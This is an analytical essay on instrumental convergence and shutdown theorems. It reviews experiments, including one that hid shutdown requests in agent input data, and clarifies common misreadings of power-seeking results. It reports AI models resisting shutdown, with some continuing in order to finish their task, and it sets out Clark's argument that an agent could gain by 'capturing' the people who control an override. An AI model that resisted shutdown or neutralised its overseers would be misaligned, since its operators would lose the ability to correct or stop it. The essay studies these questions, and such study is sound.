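In its study of instrumental reasoning, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (October 2026) followed one language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through the later stages of its training. The model is open, and its developers released intermediate versions, or *checkpoints*. After initial training on text, it went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RLVR.

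The researchers gave 16 checkpoints the same 76 tasks, on topics such as evading shutdown, self-copying and deception. GPT-4o judged whether each response expressed instrumental reasoning.

| Checkpoint | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0% |
| DPO | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 175 | 34.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 275 | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| RLVR, final | 11.8% |

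The final fall is better supported than the early peak. Between SFT and the final checkpoint, the behaviour disappeared on 13 tasks and appeared on 3, a split that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. In a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, the rate also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%. The peak at step 200 is only six tasks above the DPO figure, and a second judge model agreed with GPT-4o on just 55% of the responses there, compared with 88% at the end. However, the researchers limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which may have hidden some of the behaviour if later checkpoints reasoned at greater length.

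The assumption that training is equally likely to produce any goal consistent with it gives no reason to expect the rate to halve as RLVR continues. The researchers suggest that a checker for maths or code gives little direct incentive to gather resources or avoid being shut down. But the study measured what the model wrote, which may not reflect a stable goal. It also doesn't test the theorems about optimal policies, because the checkpoints need not be optimal and the written answers didn't affect the model's later options.

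### How much clearer instructions change

Schlatter and colleagues threatened models with shutdown partway through a set of maths problems. Grok 4 avoided shutdown 72% of the time even when instructed to comply. Thorstad reports that this rate fell to 67% when the prompt made clear that Grok 4 should allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

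Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs per condition. The test used a stricter measure, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes precedence over the task | 100% |
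| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under the last three conditions. (With no failures in 500 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence.)

The DeepMind researchers conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does. A commenter on the post disagrees with that contrast, arguing that the models do detect that staying on helps them finish, as instrumental convergence predicts, but give more weight to a clear instruction. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a narrow kind of instrumental reasoning about the assigned task and provide little evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

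I find the narrower reading more convincing, because compliance was complete once the task was finished. That reading still supports the basic argument behind the theorems, that an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown if shutdown would frustrate its goal. The counting theorems establish how many goals give an agent this reason. Neither experiment tested that, since both assigned one kind of goal and varied the instructions.

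The strong effect of wording is more relevant to Thornley's first theorem, whose third condition requires an agent to be indifferent between trajectories that differ only in attempts to manipulate the button. These models appear to treat such an attempt differently if it would defy an instruction, as Thorstad suggests an agent might. But their behavior may also reflect doubt that the shutdown was real. In 33% of Gemini's failures without a warning and 89% of those with one, its output raised the possibility that the message was part of the challenge.

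### Shutdown requests during ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested shutdown in a wider range of settings. They cut off a recording of an agent at work partway through, inserted a shutdown request and observed how a model responded. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three software datasets, with six kinds of request at ten points per task, for 63,000 tests. In the main tests, the model could check whether a request came from its trusted operator.

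Non-compliance was most common on Terminal-Bench 2, at 3.6% of tests. The rate was 1.4% on SWE-chat, which consists of real developers' sessions, and 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the verification system, and another in which they hid a shutdown request in data that the agent read during its work. In the hidden-request tests, the agent should have kept working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

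| Model | Non-compliance with verification | Non-compliance without verification | Wrongly stopped, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

A low rate of non-compliance therefore does not always show good judgement. Without verification, Gemini usually obeyed genuine requests, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the hidden requests, but also 23% of the genuine ones.

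One interpretation, based on the off-switch game, is that a request from an unknown source is a noisy signal, so an agent has less reason to defer to it. In the main Terminal-Bench tests, 39% of the non-compliant responses called the request suspicious. However, Biyani and colleagues didn't measure the models' uncertainty about what people want. The verification system also came with instructions that named the trusted operator and listed ways to respond, so its effect may not come from verification alone.

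Doubt about the source of a request can't explain every failure to comply, because on SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the system had confirmed that the request was genuine. In some of these responses, the model wrote that it wanted to finish its work first.

These tests check whether an agent shuts down when asked. They do not test the other part of the shutdown problem, because the models had no opportunity to influence whether a request arrived. Thornley's first theorem concerns that influence. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send a request would pass every test. Biyani and colleagues also point out that the models were pursuing tasks set in the prompt, so the results may not carry over to goals a model acquires in training.

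## Common misreadings of the theorems

Most misreadings of these theorems drop a condition or change what a word such as "most" or "power" refers to. They appear in newspaper essays and critics' papers, and some of the people who proved the theorems have made them too.

### "Most" as a forecast

Turner (2022) writes in the abstract of a doctoral thesis on the power-seeking results that since most agents' goals conflict with ours, "the agent would very probably resist correction". The theorems don't provide that probability, because they only count rearrangements of a reward function. A forecast also needs an assumption about how likely designers or training are to produce each rearrangement.

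In the five-state example, with average reward and five different rewards, ON is optimal in 80 of the 120 arrangements. If designers always picked one of the other 40, no agent would avoid shutdown, and the theorem would still be true. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. They also caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

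The count can change completely if designers reward a few features of a state instead of assigning each state its own number. Suppose the reward has one weight for using electricity and another for making noise. The state off does neither, A uses electricity, and B does both. If the weights are −1 and −2, in either order, off earns 0 and both A and B earn less, so OFF is average-optimal in both arrangements. This designer could never produce most of the 120 arrangements of state rewards.

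### Chains of comparisons, and the discount rate

For the environment with two rooms and a shutdown state, Thorstad states the result as a single chain: at any discount rate, for most reward functions, going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left, and going left is at least as likely to be optimal as shutting down. This summary has two problems.

Each link in a chain is a separate count, so the chain is not a single ranking, as Turner and colleagues warn in a footnote to their comparison of POWER in this environment. Suppose going right leads to a choice of two final states, while going left and shutting down lead to one each. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states. Right beats left in 16 of them and left beats shutdown in 12, but both comparisons hold in only 6.

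The other problem is the phrase "any discount rate". Proposition 6.9, the result that holds at every discount rate, requires the options after going left to contain a copy of shutdown. They don't, because the agent must first pass through the room's entrance, where it can't stay. The conclusion is false as well as unproved. Give a reward of 1 to seven of the eight states and 0 to the remaining one, and take any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1:

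| Where the 0 is | Going left optimal? | Shutdown optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand entrance | No | Yes |
| The left-hand state where the agent can stay | No | Yes |
| Shutdown | Yes | No |
| Any of the other five states | Yes | Yes |

Shutdown is therefore optimal in two arrangements and going left in one. Under average reward, the entrance no longer matters and each is optimal in one. This is consistent with Corollary 6.14, which does cover shutdown. Thorstad's objections to the theorem don't depend on the slip.

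### Ending up in a state and entering it

Thorstad also explains the result by saying that agents tend to avoid "1-cycles", defined as states that lead only to themselves. Turner and colleagues use the term for any state where the agent *can* stay, and call a state it can't leave "terminal". The corollary is about one chosen 1-cycle at a time, and it shows that average-optimal agents tend not to end up in that one.

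Under either definition, agents needn't avoid such states in general. Every course in the five-state example ends in a state that the agent can't leave. For the broader definition, consider a corridor that leads to two rooms:

```
start ---> c        (can stay at c, or move on)
           c ---> X (stays forever)
           c ---> Y (stays forever)
```

If c, X and Y have three different rewards, average-optimal agents enter c under every arrangement of those rewards but settle there in only a third of them. Agents that tend not to end up in a state may therefore still tend to enter it, unless they can't leave it, as with shutdown.

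### POWER and power over people

The result that optimal agents tend to seek POWER does not imply that AI systems will tend to take power from people. POWER measures how well an agent can achieve a range of its own possible goals. An MDP with one agent doesn't represent anyone else's options, so a theorem about it can't show that those options shrink. A robot that unlocks a door for itself and a gardener may increase both its own POWER and the gardener's options.

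Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would harm others by accumulating resources, but they acknowledge that nobody yet formally understands whether, when or why seeking POWER disempowers other agents.

Thorstad uses the term *premise shifting* for the gap between what an argument for catastrophe needs and what the theorem shows. The argument needs the premise that many agents would pursue some aim far enough to disempower humanity permanently, but the theorem is about avoiding shutdown. Its result belongs later in the argument, as a reply to the objection that people could simply switch off an agent that was already trying to take over, and doesn't establish that the agent would try to do so.

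Thorstad considers two ways to fill the gap. The first is that an agent keeps its options open by taking resources from people. But disempowering people could close off other options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with, and an agent that values options need not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that seeking POWER is dangerous in itself. But a stronger position also helps an agent whose goal is to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

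This objection is right about what the theorem proves. A more modest worry remains, since an agent with an ordinary mistake in its goal is a bigger problem if its designers can't turn it off.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, approaches people's power more directly, without counting goals. An agent that regards its goal as settled benefits from making an override less likely, because people could use one to stop it from achieving that goal. This may be true even if the goal is to maximise human welfare. Suppose the goal adds up the welfare of a million people equally, and ten of them control the override. Sacrificing those ten people's entire welfare would reduce the total by only 0.001%, so, leaving aside the effort involved, "capturing" them is worthwhile for the agent if it prevents a larger loss from overrides. The argument assumes that the agent sees no value in being corrected.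 Clark also concedes that it gives the direction of an incentive but not its size, and so doesn't predict what an agent will do.

### From rewards on states to utilities on histories

Another misreading is that a sufficiently rational agent will probably avoid shutdown, because it has coherent preferences and therefore maximises expected utility, and most utility functions favour avoiding shutdown.

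The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms support the second step, but they don't restrict what the utility function is about. It could assign utility to the agent's final state or to its whole *history*, meaning everything it observes and does from start to finish. The power-seeking theorems for MDPs count reward functions on states, so applying them to utility functions on histories requires a new count.

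If utility can depend on the agent's actions, any behaviour maximises some utility function. For any rule that picks a definite action in every situation, we can assign utility 1 to each history in which the agent follows the rule throughout and 0 to every other history. Following the rule then guarantees the maximum utility. The rule could be to twitch in a fixed pattern or to shut down immediately. An agent that follows it is coherent, and nobody can exploit it by offering it a series of bad trades.

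A two-step example shows what happens to the count. The agent first chooses OFF or ON, then presses a red or blue key. If it chose ON, the screen shows the key's colour. If it chose OFF, the keys do nothing and the screen stays blank.

Suppose first that utility depends only on what is on the screen. There are three possibilities (blank, red and blue), and blank is the best in a third of the arrangements, so most favour ON. Now let utility depend on the keys as well. There are four histories:

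- OFF, then the red key
- OFF, then the blue key
- ON, then the red key
- ON, then the blue key

There are 24 ways to assign four different utilities to these four histories, and in exactly 12 of them the best history begins with OFF. Swapping the utilities of the OFF and ON histories that share a keypress turns each assignment that favours OFF into one that favours ON, and vice versa. The tendency to avoid shutdown has disappeared, although the environment is the same.

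With ten keypresses instead of one, a third kind of utility also gives a different answer. The table shows how often OFF is best when the rearranged numbers are all different.

| What the numbers attach to | One keypress | Ten keypresses |
|---|---|---|
| Each screen, added up over time | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The whole sequence of screens | 1/3 | 1/1,025 |
| The whole sequence of screens and keypresses | 1/2 | 1/2 |

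The first row is the kind of reward an MDP uses. The best plan is to keep the best screen showing, so only three possibilities matter however long the episode lasts. In the second row, ON leads to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ colour sequences and OFF to just one, a much stronger tendency than in the MDP. In the third row, each choice leads to 1,024 histories. (If a shut-down agent pressed no keys, OFF would lead to only one. The same question about what to record after shutdown arose in the dispute between Ofer and Turner.)

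So coherence alone is no reason to expect an agent to avoid shutdown. The argument also needs the premise that the agent cares about outcomes rather than arbitrary patterns of its own actions. This premise is plausible for agents whose developers reward them for finishing tasks, but it comes from facts about training, not the axioms. The third row doesn't make the theorems empty, though. If an agent cares only about which state it ends up in, the existence of other utility functions doesn't change what it will do.

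### "Uncertain agents always defer"

In a *New York Times* essay, Russell (2019) wrote that if machines are uncertain about our objectives, "no matter how intelligent they become, machines will always defer to humans". Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quoted the passage on a technology blog. An article in *Scientific American* similarly argues that a robot unsure of human values benefits from being switched off, and that it may never become completely certain of those values.

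An agent that is only slightly uncertain about what people want may still act without asking them. In Neth's version of Russell's hotel example, an assistant that is 90% confident books the hotel without asking if more than about 1.2% of the human's answers are wrong. Greater intelligence can make an agent less likely to ask, because the more it learns about what people want, the less it gains from asking them.

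An uncertain agent defers if it expects the human's decision to be better than its own by more than the utility lost by asking. Clark's version is more careful than the popular ones, and limits the claim to cases where the agent's beliefs are well calibrated and the human is sufficiently rational.

### "The shutdown theorems prove that corrigibility is impossible"

Thornley's first theorem shows that an agent will try to influence its shutdown button if it meets six conditions *and* prefers what follows one state of the button to what follows the other. A designer can avoid this result by building an agent that fails one of the conditions or lacks the preference. In Thornley's paperclip example, a neutral agent allows shutdown even though resisting would produce more paperclips on average. Clark observes that the argument in *The Veto Variable*, which assumes complete preferences, doesn't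 cover this proposal either.

Nayebi's undecidability result can be misread in a similar way. For every checking algorithm, there is some agent that it fails to judge correctly, but it doesn't follow that there is a single agent that every algorithm fails to judge correctly. For any particular agent in a particular environment, the right answer is either "safe" or "unsafe", and a trivial program that always prints that answer gets it right.

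### "Vanishing regret means safe"

If an agent's average regret falls to zero, its total losses become small relative to the time it has been running. Suppose an agent causes an accident on its first day, loses 500 points of reward, and then performs perfectly. After a million steps, its total regret is still 500, but its average regret is only 0.0005 per step. Harms that the reward function leaves out don't add to regret.

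The guarantee is more meaningful if regret itself measures safety, as in the first result by Plaut and colleagues. Even then, the agent is only about as safe as its mentor.

### "The assumptions are unrealistic, so the theorem is irrelevant"

When a theorem's assumption fails, the theorem no longer guarantees its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. A critic who points out that no real agent is perfectly optimal, or that few real environments are fully observable, still needs to show that the proof depends heavily on that assumption. The symmetry argument turned out not to need optimality, since Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with the weaker condition of retargetability. The copy condition matters much more, as the two-room environment shows.

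It also matters whether an idealisation makes the designer's task easier or harder. In the off-switch game, a perfectly rational human makes deference easier to achieve, so a proof that the agent defers to such a human may not hold for real people. The same idealisation strengthens a negative result. Garber and colleagues showed that an AI can do best by sometimes bypassing a human who is perfectly rational but lacks some of the AI's information. The fact that real people are less rational is a poor objection to this result, because their mistakes usually give the AI less reason to ask them.

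Studying optimal behaviour can also help test a design. If a training method would produce a dangerous agent at the optimum, its designers should be able to explain why training will stop at a safer policy.

### A checklist for reading a theorem

Five questions catch most of these errors:

- What does the theorem count? It might be rewards on states, weights on features, utilities on histories or goals that fit the training.
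- How does it weigh them? A share of rearrangements is a probability only if each one is equally likely.
- Which discount rates does it cover? A result about average reward may fail at 0.9, and a result for rates "close enough to 1" may not specify how close.
- In what order do "for every", "most" and "there is" come? "For each pair of options, most goals agree" is weaker than "most goals agree about every pair".
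- What kind of agent does it assume, and where does the proof use that assumption?
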